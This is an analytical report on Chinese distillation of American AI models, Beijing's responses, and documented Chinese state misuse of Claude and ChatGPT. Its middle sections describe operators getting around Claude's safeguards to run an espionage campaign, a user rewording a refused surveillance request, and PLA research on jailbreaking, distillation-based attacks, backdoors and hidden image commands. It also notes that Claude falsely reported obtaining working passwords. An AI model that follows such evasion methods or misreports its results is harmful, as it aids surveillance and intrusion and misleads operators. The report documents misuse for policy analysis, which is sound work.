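Evidence now comes from Chinese sources too. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation, or training on American models' output, had spread from research into industry, and that Beijing encourages it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. This makes it hard to dismiss the practice as something American companies made up. The documents are weaker evidence of how much Chinese developers gain from it, and Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading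 model's full capabilities.

The sceptics have interests too. Huang says openly that wider use of AI, wherever it comes from, sells more Nvidia computers. Beren's employer distills from other companies' models. Many firms that sell chips or cloud computing to people who run open models signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions" on such models.

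By August OpenAI and Google had also signed the letter, but Anthropic had not. OpenAI and Google had both reported distillation campaigns against their own models, but signing didn't require them to drop those complaints, because the letter supports "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying.

An independent check would help most here. Sokhansanj and Fedasiuk both want CAISI or a similar body to provide one, though Fedasiuk is much more worried about China.

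### Losing users to Chinese models

Some critics think closing access would weaken the United States even if it slowed China down. Foreign customers who lose an American model, or fear losing it, have a reason to build on something else. *Open platforms beat power plays*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares this with chips, where Chinese production advanced slowly for decades and then got a strong push when the United States limited China's access. In Fortune (2026), the technology analyst Neil Shah called the June order "a great move for China".

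Chinese open-weight models are a natural alternative for companies that fear losing access to US AI, because no government can switch off a downloaded copy. After the order, the French telecoms company Orange told Reuters that Europe needs AI that nobody can turn off "on a whim" (*US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). Orange compared running a Chinese model on European machines to buying a painting in China and taking it home.

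There is little sign so far that many users left because of the restrictions. Siemens and other European companies said they were already mixing American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one supplier. Fortune reports that Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, but that ranking covers roughly the week of the order and probably reflects low prices more than lost access.

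The United States also has advantages that frustrated customers can't easily replace. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the analyst Anton Leicht judges that no other country, including China, is close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. Most of the customers at stake are outside China, so American companies could keep serving them while refusing Chinese developers. The argument is therefore much stronger against sweeping orders like the one in June than against Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies.

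The Little Tech Association and the signers of the Microsoft letter want the United States to compete by offering its own strong open-weight models. The association would accept targeted safeguards on Chinese models. The PLA could download the American models, as it could under Fedasiuk's similar proposal.

Xu also suggests that leaving access open enough for some distillation to continue might keep Chinese developers behind, because they would go on imitating American models instead of learning to do without them. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to see the same risk in imitation. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang banned ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude could close the gap but would hardly ever put ByteDance ahead. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. Xu's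 suggestion also holds only if Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying, which Beren and Lambert deny and Xu himself doubts for the biggest companies.

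## How the Chinese government and Chinese developers answer

The American sceptics mostly accept that Chinese developers broke the rules, but the Chinese government does not. Its spokespeople say that every AI company distills, and that the US government is calling it theft to hold China back.

### What Beijing says

China's Foreign Ministry called the claims "utterly groundless" on 24 April 2026, the day after the White House memo, according to *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. China's embassy in Washington opposed the "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, but also told reporters that China "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, the American radio station WYSU (2026) reported.

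After Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable, a Foreign Ministry spokesman attributed China's AI progress to "self-reliance" (Gokce (2026), *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). Four days later, the Commerce Ministry gave a fuller answer in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that some Chinese models already lead the world. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none. CSET, which translated the text, notes that the ministry rejected the accusation of distilling American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the ministry would have little need to defend distillation if Chinese companies hadn't distilled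 American models.

China's Commerce Ministry gave its longest reply on 9 September, after the American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI by name. The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* translates it in full. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that helps poorer countries catch up. It accused Washington of using security agencies to protect particular companies, and objected to the "broad geographical restrictions and other unfair terms" in some American AI companies' user agreements.

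That last complaint matters most for the question of restrictions because it challenges the rules themselves. Anthropic describes its ban on Chinese-owned customers as a security measure, but the Commerce Ministry considers such bans an abuse of market power, so it may not think a company that gets around them has done anything wrong. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports that the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against the companies, and that it offered talks.

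None of these replies addresses the details in the September advisory, which described how companies routed their requests and how teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the Foreign Ministry did not respond to these details, and that none of the six companies was known to have done so either. The state-run Global Times objected that the agencies had provided no evidence. Its report, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), also quotes Liu Wei, a Beijing academic, who accuses Washington of forcibly linking companies' technical work to the Chinese government and military. Liu has a point that a company's conduct is different from the state's, although Chinese law and procurement do connect companies to the state.

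Chinese officials may have been a little more flexible in private. In July, US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. According to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitment. Three people told Reuters about the American warning, but the account of the Chinese reply comes from a single US official. China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters' questions.

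This offer may mean very little, because it depends on what counts as theft. A government that regards distillation as normal could promise to punish theft without ever punishing distillation. China's government also promotes the technique at home. In January, eight Chinese agencies published a policy on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial use. But the government documents that Reuters reviewed contain no instructions for companies to distill American models.

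### What the developers say

A day before the White House accusation, Moonshot denied rumours that Kimi K3 was a distilled model. Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that the jump in performance came mainly from original changes to the model's architecture and not from distilling or replicating an existing model (Li, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*).

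Huang described three techniques behind K3. The first is a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Huang said it lets the model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens of training data as it normally would from 40 trillion. The second is a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of a text to one another. With Moonshot's version, training on a text ten times as long takes only ten times as much computation, whereas the computation for standard attention grows with the square of the length. The third changes how the model's layers pass information to each other. Huang said this keeps training stable in a very large model and makes the model 25 percent more efficient to run.

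If these figures are right, they reflect real engineering advances that a developer can't get by collecting a rival's answers. But they don't settle the accusation, because a company could invent a better attention mechanism and still train the model on Claude's answers. Huang's denial is about what explains K3's performance, and Li reports no answer from him to Anthropic's accusation in February.

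State media make the same argument more combatively. Science and Technology Daily's *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026) compares distillation to copying homework, which it says won't earn anyone good grades. It relies mainly on Nathan Lambert, who has praised Moonshot's researchers and thinks Chinese companies are very good at building models. The newspaper leaves out his view that Moonshot collected enough of Claude's output to make a real difference to its earlier models. But some of Moonshot's American critics accept part of its defence. Li reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI publicly attacked K3 but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

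Chinese researchers are often more candid than the ministries. According to Reuters, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained an Alibaba model on answers from OpenAI's o1 and warned in its paper that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

Chinese developers have also asked the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. The ministry did not comment. If the account is accurate, the companies recognise a distinction that the Commerce Ministry's statements blur. The account is also evidence against the idea that Beijing ordered the copying, since a company under orders would hardly need to ask. The companies more likely asked because they feared American sanctions.

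### The charge of hypocrisy

Chinese critics accuse the Americans of hypocrisy. They say that American companies distill Chinese models, and that the American labs built their own models on data they took without asking.

The Commerce Ministry gave no examples of the first, but some exist. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), the fullest Chinese statement of the case, instead cites Cursor, an American coding company. Cursor promoted its Composer 2 model as its own work, and only admitted that it had started from Kimi K2.5 after developers found a Kimi label in the model's responses.

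Cursor's behaviour was embarrassing, but the company had further trained Moonshot's published weights, which isn't distillation. Moonshot had released K2.5 for others to build on, while Anthropic forbids the distillation it accuses Moonshot of. The examples show that learning from other companies' models is normal, which Anthropic and the White House both accept, but not that it is normal to do so through thousands of false accounts.

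The second charge is more damaging. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, a survey of Chinese commentary from early 2026, found that the phrase "the thief crying thief" recurred in responses to Anthropic's accusations. The Fudan analysis cites the lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic for downloading about 7 million pirated books. In June 2025 a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let the claims about the pirated copies go ahead. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

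This undermines Anthropic's moral standing more than its evidence, because a company that pirated books can still count fraudulent accounts correctly. The US agencies reply that distillers got around access controls, whereas the American labs scraped the open web. The Next Web calls this a real distinction but a narrower one than the word "theft" suggests. The distinction also doesn't do much to defend Anthropic's use of pirated books, which were not published on the open web.

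Some Chinese commentary is friendlier to Anthropic. Xinzhi Observatory, a column quoted by ChinaTalk, argues that the company fears unconstrained, powerful AI in anyone's hands, and that this explains why it both accused the Chinese developers and refused the Pentagon.

The Fudan paper strongly defends Chinese developers but, unlike the ministries, acknowledges that they would miss access to American models. It predicts that American measures against distillation will raise the cost of the late stages of training in the short term and leave a shortage of high-quality synthetic data (training material written by AI models). In the longer term, it predicts that a cut-off would push Chinese developers into more basic innovation.

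### Han Shuo's compulsory licence

Han Shuo, an intellectual property scholar at Xiangtan University, goes further than the Commerce Ministry and wants Chinese law to create a compulsory licence, which would let Chinese developers distill a foreign model for a set fee even if its owner objected. In an article that Cheung summarises, Han reviews the terms of service of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and concludes that their clauses against distillation are practically unenforceable. Copyright protects expression, not function, and in Han's view a distiller takes only the model's function. Han justifies the licence as resistance to AI hegemony and "malicious monopolies".

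Lawyers outside mainland China agree with much of the argument about copyright. Like Sokhansanj, Guan at the University of Hong Kong finds in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* that American copyright law excludes most model outputs. Guan adds that trade secret law permits reverse engineering. Contract law is harder for Han to dismiss. In *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, Hulse, Newby and their colleagues at an American law firm write that unauthorised distillation would probably breach the provider's terms. Guan notes that such terms bind only under certain conditions, including that the two sides have a contract with each other. A developer that buys Claude's answers from a proxy service may have no contract with Anthropic.

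Chinese law might help the American companies. In *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, a guide to AI disputes from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026) warn that large-scale scraping of a platform's data without permission can be unfair competition if the scraper free-rides on the platform's work or replaces its service. They are writing about public platforms, but an American company could try the same argument about its model's answers. *人工智能3.0* (2025), from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, includes a commentary on China's first case about using another company's model structure and parameters without permission. That case doesn't directly cover distillation, because a distiller never obtains the model itself.

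A compulsory licence could protect Chinese developers from claims like these in Chinese courts, but it would help them much less with access. Beijing can't make Anthropic open an account, so a licensed distiller would still need false identities or a proxy, and the US government could still impose sanctions. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Han's argument about copyright, because if the law doesn't protect what distillers take, it isn't clear why they need a licence.

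Han does not treat all licences as obstacles. In *Intellectual Property Risks and Compliance Strategies on the User Side*, Han and Ding (2026) discuss breaches of open-source model licences as a legal risk for users to manage. The compulsory licence remains one scholar's idea. The Commerce Ministry shares Han's view that the American terms are illegitimate, but it did not propose anything like a compulsory licence in July or September.

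### China's own restrictions and the military

China's binding rules on AI mainly restrict what the public can read and write. Its first regulation dedicated to generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023 and put duties on both providers and users, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *人工智能的法律探究* (2024). The Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national security or incites people to overthrow the state. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

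Older internet rules also require content platforms to manage users' accounts, review what they post and inspect pages in real time, among other duties (Zhong Lun, 2024). Companies must therefore watch their users, whereas Anthropic's usage rules forbid several kinds of surveillance. The Interim Measures also let the internet regulator have foreign services blocked if they don't comply, which makes it harder for Beijing to complain about American geographical restrictions.

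The two countries' concerns are closer on catastrophic risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers the use of AI to help make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the risk of people losing control of AI systems. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments, one of which was to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Both documents are voluntary. A Chinese developer that trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents is following Chinese guidance as well as imitating American practice.

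None of this binds the PLA. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover a model running on a military network. The framework is guidance, and the companies' commitments are promises about their own conduct. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which makes its own regulations. If the PLA obtained a copy of an American model without its original restrictions, China's civilian rules would not require the PLA to add new ones.

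Chinese companies are also poorly placed to set limits of their own. ChinaTalk found many Chinese observers who thought their country had long ago settled whether a commercial AI company could decide what the military did with its technology, and that nobody there had ever pretended it could. A poster on a Taiwanese forum asked whether DeepSeek's founder would dare to tell the PLA which uses were off limits.

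The Defence Ministry has said little about the subject. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was aiding China's military and intelligence operations. *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025) describes the ministry's response as a brief rebuttal in which its spokesman objected to "slander and smear".

China has some public debate about autonomous weapons. In February 2025 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published an article by the scholar Zhu Qichao on who is responsible when such a weapon makes a mistake. Zhu called keeping these weapons within human ethics one of the biggest challenges in developing them. The article set no rule, but ChinaTalk takes its publication in the People's Daily as a sign that China's leaders have not yet decided.

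## What is known about use by the Chinese state and military

Most of what outsiders know about the Chinese state's use of American models comes from the companies that sell them, because Chinese ministries respond to accusations only with general denials. Anthropic and OpenAI can read many of their customers' prompts, and both publish accounts of users they have banned.

These cases differ in how directly they involve the state. A police officer who compiles a watch list with Claude is doing the state's work. A military researcher who publishes an experiment works for the state but may have chosen the subject independently. A company that copies a model to improve its chatbot is the least directly connected to the state, unless someone in government told it to do so.

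The companies' accounts are limited because the companies keep their logs private, choose which cases to publish, and know only about the users they caught. Neither can say how common such use is.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

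The campaign was unusual because its human operators did so little. They chose the targets, and their software split the work into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. The operators approved the main steps, such as launching an attack or taking particular data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

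Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself, based on the pace and pattern of the requests, which at times reached several operations per second. This is good evidence that nobody was typing the requests, but weaker evidence of how much Claude contributed to the result, because the human operators made the most important decisions.

Claude was also unreliable at hacking. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. They relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. A government with experienced hackers could presumably have carried out the same break-ins without Claude, though it would have needed more people or more time.

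The operators evaded Claude's safeguards for long enough to launch the campaign. Anthropic's monitoring on the server eventually detected their sustained activity, but the group had already got into some networks. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims.

The attribution is the weakest part of the account. Anthropic calls the group well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and thinks it handed its access to other teams for longer operations. A state agency or a large contractor might work like that. Anthropic names no ministry or military unit and gives no evidence connecting the group to the Chinese government. It may have good reason to keep such evidence secret, since publishing it would teach the hackers what to hide. When Anthropic mentioned the campaign again in September 2026, it used the softer phrase "suspected state-sponsored".

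### Police and state security offices

The later cases include more information about who the users were. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and for several of them it states how confident Anthropic is about who was involved. It describes the cases as the company's most notable and says they aren't typical of misuse.

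| Work done with Claude | Who Anthropic thinks was behind it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring dissent in China and abroad, in three linked operations | A municipal cyber police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau |
| Dossiers on religious leaders across Asia | A government-aligned intelligence operation; one user claimed to be a state information security officer |
| Tracking and recruiting Uyghurs in Syria | A contractor for state security (low confidence) |
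| Briefings on dissidents and foreign media | A contractor with government clients (medium confidence) |
| Targeting software for electronic warfare | A defence researcher linked to institutions including the PLA Academy of Military Sciences |
| Specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer seeking work from the PLA Navy |
| Reports on foreign directed-energy weapons | A self-described defence intelligence writer leading a team of three |
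| Hacking aimed at about 50 organisations | Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, two of them undergraduates; not attributed to the state |

The operations against dissent show the clearest link to the state. According to Anthropic, the cyber police unit used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports for supervisors. The student used Claude to write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close monitoring or a coercive summons. Claude had refused an earlier version of that request.

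The state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad. The bureau also asked Claude for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It then wrote a manual of its methods, which included a prompt instructing Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

The manual matters because earlier evidence pointed to individuals. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes users apparently connected to Chinese government bodies. One wanted help writing a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of movements by Uyghurs classed as high-risk. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone built it, and judged that the activity it saw was consistent with individual use rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. The manual is evidence of more than individual use because an office wrote it to instruct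 its staff, although it comes from only one local bureau.

In the Syrian case, the user spoke no Arabic. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived and helped identify people who might be open to recruitment. The user looked particularly for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Only someone who can involve the police there could use those relatives as leverage, which supports a connection to state security. Anthropic nonetheless has low confidence in its view that the user was a contractor. Claude refused some of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation.

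OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a useful comparison case, because OpenAI could check some of the user's claims. In October 2025, someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

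The report mentioned a hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found on several platforms in posts that didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. Hardly anyone had seen the posts. The most viewed of these images on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views.

The same user's reports described a much larger operation, with 300 staff in one province and equivalent teams elsewhere. According to the reports, the teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. If it is true, the organisation used ChatGPT mostly for editing and did its operational work with models it could run itself.

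Anthropic and OpenAI also both found police-linked users working against the same person, a Chinese exile who posts protest footage on X under the name "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher". The companies are competitors with separate logs, so the overlap makes it harder to dismiss the general pattern as one company's invention, though it doesn't confirm either company's identification of a particular user.

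### Weapons work

The most important military case is the targeting software, which Anthropic describes as a suite of about 16 modules for electronic warfare (the use of radio and radar signals to detect, jam or deceive an enemy). The user produced 12 versions. The software estimated what an opponent's radars could detect and how well jamming would work against them, and it ranked targets by value and vulnerability. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air-defence batteries and major air bases.

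This user apparently sent a target list, or at least a simulated one, to an American company, although one would expect secrecy to keep a military user from doing so. Anthropic used account data and content flagged by its safeguards to link the user to several Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research body. This connects the user to the PLA but does not show that the PLA commissioned the software or ever used it.

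The same user also ran a separate model on an internal network and connected the software to it. This suggests that a user could reduce the secrecy problem by having Claude write the code and a private model handle the sensitive data later. Anthropic does not say that the user planned this. But in another case, a consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service that ran entirely on local models. Banning the consultant's account did not affect the finished platform, so a state can keep using software that a hosted model helped build even after a ban ends access to the model.

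The other two weapons cases look more like office work. In one, Claude helped write a proposal of more than 200 pages for the anti-torpedo system and criticised each draft as a hostile reviewer. It also helped build parts of the fire-control software. In the other, the user gathered public information about microwave weapons and their suppliers for briefings to senior officials. Work like this probably saves a defence manufacturer or an intelligence office a lot of time, but neither case shows that Claude supplied knowledge they couldn't have found elsewhere.

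Anthropic also reports several cases of risky biological research, some of it with military connections. It does not name the countries involved, so these cases can't be used as evidence about China.

All these cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Possible reasons are the additional safeguards on those models and the short time Fable had been on sale.

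### What military researchers published

PLA-linked researchers were adapting American models before distillation became a diplomatic dispute. In a 2024 paper, researchers from several institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences, described ChatBIT, a tool for military questions that they had built by further training an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. They did this even though Meta's licence prohibited military use. The project involved no distillation and no hosted service.

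The main evidence about distillation by military researchers is Cheung's July 2026 review of dozens of Chinese papers. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, published the review. Cheung names the American teacher model in four of the papers. One is by a team at Guizhou Minzu University that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the other three have links to the armed forces or the weapons industry.

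The PLA unit that distilled GPT-3.5 to summarise code reported no significant difference between GPT-3.5's summaries and the student model's in accuracy, completeness or concision. The journal *Command Control & Simulation* published the completed experiment in 2025. Cheung writes that the unit "may be" part of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. Cheung appears to infer this from the unit's cover number, since numbers beginning with 96 belong to that force. The paper is about documenting software, so it wouldn't be missile research even if the unit were confirmed as part of the Rocket Force.

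In a study published in 2024, researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, to teach a small model to reason step by step. They had OpenAI's InstructGPT produce eight answers to each question, corrected the weak ones by hand and trained the small model on the results. They reported that this greatly improved its performance. This too was an experiment, and Cheung cites no evidence that the police used the model.

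The third teacher was Claude, which researchers at the North University of China, a civilian university with roots in the weapons industry, used to train a small program that sorts text into categories. They proposed using the program for social media monitoring and content moderation. A proposal is not a working surveillance system, and social media companies everywhere need software that sorts posts.

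None of these tasks needs a frontier model. InstructGPT dates from January 2022 and GPT-3.5 from later that year. Cheung replies that Chinese journals publish one or two years after the work is done, so the papers show only a minimum of what Chinese researchers can do. This is a reasonable warning that newer work could be going on unseen, but it doesn't show that the PLA has distilled a current frontier model.

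Cheung also draws stronger conclusions from some of the papers than their titles support. As evidence that researchers are learning to hide distillation, the review cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The paper is about an attacker among the participants who plants a hidden flaw in the shared model and uses distillation to make the tampering harder to notice, not about secretly copying an American chatbot.

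In another paper, researchers from the Air Force Engineering University and two other PLA bodies distilled several models into a substitute and then practised attacking it. Cheung thinks the purpose was to build better tools for distillation, but the paper's title describes an attack method based on distillation, which suggests that the researchers distilled the models in order to attack. If so, the work could still threaten American models, but through sabotage rather than copying. In a separate paper, researchers from the PLA's Army Engineering University survey work on jailbreaking and propose distilling attack methods into small, fast tools, which they say work very well against commercial models with strong safeguards.

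Three of the review's notes also seem to have been swapped. The note for the claim about the Claude text classifier cites a paper on hidden commands in images and military command systems. The note for the claim about commands hidden in pictures of tanks cites a paper on attacking watermarks, and the note for the claim about removing watermarks cites a paper on classifying text with limited hardware. Each title fits one of the other two claims, so this looks like a clerical error, and the papers may well contain what Cheung reports. But the review as printed credits the work on Claude to the wrong authors.

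The paper on hidden commands is also about defence. The researchers tested whether GPT-4o and two versions of Claude would follow instructions in text concealed in an image. An army that plans to put AI in its command systems has an obvious reason to study such attacks.

After these corrections, the review still shows that people in the PLA and the People's Armed Police used American models as teachers and saw no need to hide it. It doesn't show a large programme for extracting frontier capabilities. Cheung acknowledges that most of the published work on surveillance distils Chinese models. For instance, engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group shrank a large model so that it could run inside a street camera and recognise faces. That sort of distillation only makes a model fit on a small chip.

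### Chinese models in state hands

Military buyers seem to prefer Chinese models where they have a choice. In the procurement document for a system to command unmanned vehicles, the buyer asked for DeepSeek, and Wildeford and Bearman found PLA requests for other tools built on DeepSeek's models. Such documents are better evidence of what the armed forces want to buy than of what works.

Anthropic found that Moonshot had been forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the PLA. The user had uploaded surveillance data about one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally.

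DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools. These customers included engineers building a case-management system for a city's police. The system had a tool that compared people's movements with police records.

If Anthropic is right, both groups used an American frontier model for surveillance without knowing it. Because they had chosen Chinese models, their use of it is poor evidence that the state wants American ones. Their requests could reach Claude only through a Chinese company's online service. A copy of DeepSeek on a closed military network couldn't forward requests to Claude, so the discovery reveals little about the systems in the procurement documents.

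The fact that the companies sent PLA camera footage and police records to an American competitor is some evidence that Beijing does not run the copying. A security service that supervised them closely would be unlikely to let them do this. More likely, the companies kept the forwarding from the government, as they did from their other customers. Officials could still have known about distillation in general.

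### What the companies did and what the government knew

The joint advisory that the three American security agencies issued on 8 September 2026 is the most detailed official accusation so far. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They also alleged that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025, and that Alibaba had used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models.

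The agencies accused MiniMax of collecting chains of thought and material for reinforcement learning, and StepFun of extracting reasoning and coding skills. They said Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

The agencies were much more cautious about the Chinese government's involvement. According to The Next Web, they wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a judgement that officials probably knew about the campaigns. It does not claim that they asked for them, paid for them or received the results. Intelligence agencies might keep proof of government direction secret to protect a source, but the phrase is not evidence that such proof exists.

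Chinese officials must have known about the campaigns by July 2026, because the US Commerce Department had raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and Anthropic had made its first accusations public in February. It would be more revealing if they had known in late 2024 and let the campaigns continue.

News coverage can easily present an accusation against companies as one against the state. For example, the news site CyberScoop wrote that the scale of the copying shows that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. But the sentence it quotes from the advisory calls distillation the core of "their AI development strategy", where "their" means the companies.

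Anthropic's September report attributes campaigns to seven Chinese developers. Its list overlaps with the agencies' but adds Xiaomi and SenseTime and omits StepFun. Anthropic counted more than 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026. Sokhansanj had based part of his scepticism on Anthropic's much lower February count for DeepSeek, so the new count weakens that part of his argument. These figures don't show whether the government was involved.

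The Chinese policy documents that Reuters reviewed support distillation but contain no instruction to copy American models. Shanghai and Shenzhen have also promoted techniques that reduce the need for computing power. A factory could follow these policies without any American model by shrinking a Qwen model to run on its own machines.

Beijing seems to tolerate the use of output from American models. Reuters describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers explained how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In another, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems, and used the plans to train a smaller model. The researchers would probably not have published this work if they had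 expected trouble from their own government. Any official could have read the papers, which fits the agencies' word "awareness".

### How far up the evidence reaches

Chinese state users can clearly use hosted American models. Police offices, contractors and at least one researcher with PLA links got access to Claude even though Anthropic doesn't sell it in China, and some of them kept it long enough to build daily routines around it. It is much less clear that the armed forces can make their own copy of a frontier model. The published military experiments used the outputs of old models to train new ones for narrow tasks. A copy of a more recent model would more likely come from a company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

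It is also well established that some offices are willing to use Western models for banned purposes. Anthropic's ban on surveillance did not deter the bureau that wrote the manual, nor did its ban on weapons work deter the designer of the Taiwan scenario. It is not known how typical these users are. Anthropic and OpenAI have published perhaps a dozen such cases in about a year, a small number for a country with a vast police and military bureaucracy. The real number could be far higher, because the companies miss some users. But most offices may use Chinese models instead, as the law-enforcement user's reports to ChatGPT suggest.

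There is no public evidence that China's leaders ordered anyone to use or copy American models. The espionage campaign comes closest, if Anthropic's attribution is correct. Someone in the state presumably wanted those networks broken into, but they may not have chosen the hackers' tools. The bureau's manual is a kind of instruction, though it came from a local office. The lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because an order would probably be secret, and a provider can see what users type but not what their superiors told them. Better evidence against a central programme is that developers had to ask a ministry which uses were acceptable, and that two of them sent the state's own surveillance data to Anthropic.

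The argument for restricting access can hold even if Beijing gave no order. A bigger weakness is that a state user may lose little when an American model refuses a request. The campaign against Takaichi is the clearest published case in which someone could observe what happened after a refusal, and the operators continued without ChatGPT.

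## How much capability copying transfers

Chinese state offices can often turn to a Chinese model when an American one refuses them. Copying therefore matters to the state mainly because it may improve Chinese models, and people disagree widely about how much it does. Nathan Lambert called DeepSeek's early use of Claude negligible, while Anthropic's head of national security policy thinks the American lead would be two or three times as long without copying.

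### What developers do with the answers

In the original technical sense of distillation, a student model learns to match the probability that a teacher model assigns to each possible next word. Lambert explains in Interconnects that this isn't possible through an API, which doesn't provide the necessary information. A developer copying Claude or GPT can only collect what the model writes and train on that. CNAS describes four uses for this text.

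**Synthetic data** can consist of problems, worked solutions or scenarios for an AI agent to handle. The developer can use it in pre-training, when the student learns from a very large body of text, or in fine-tuning, when the student learns to imitate good answers. The teacher can also supply only the prompts. Lambert says that a fine-tuning set has about a million prompts and that getting good ones is often the hardest part.

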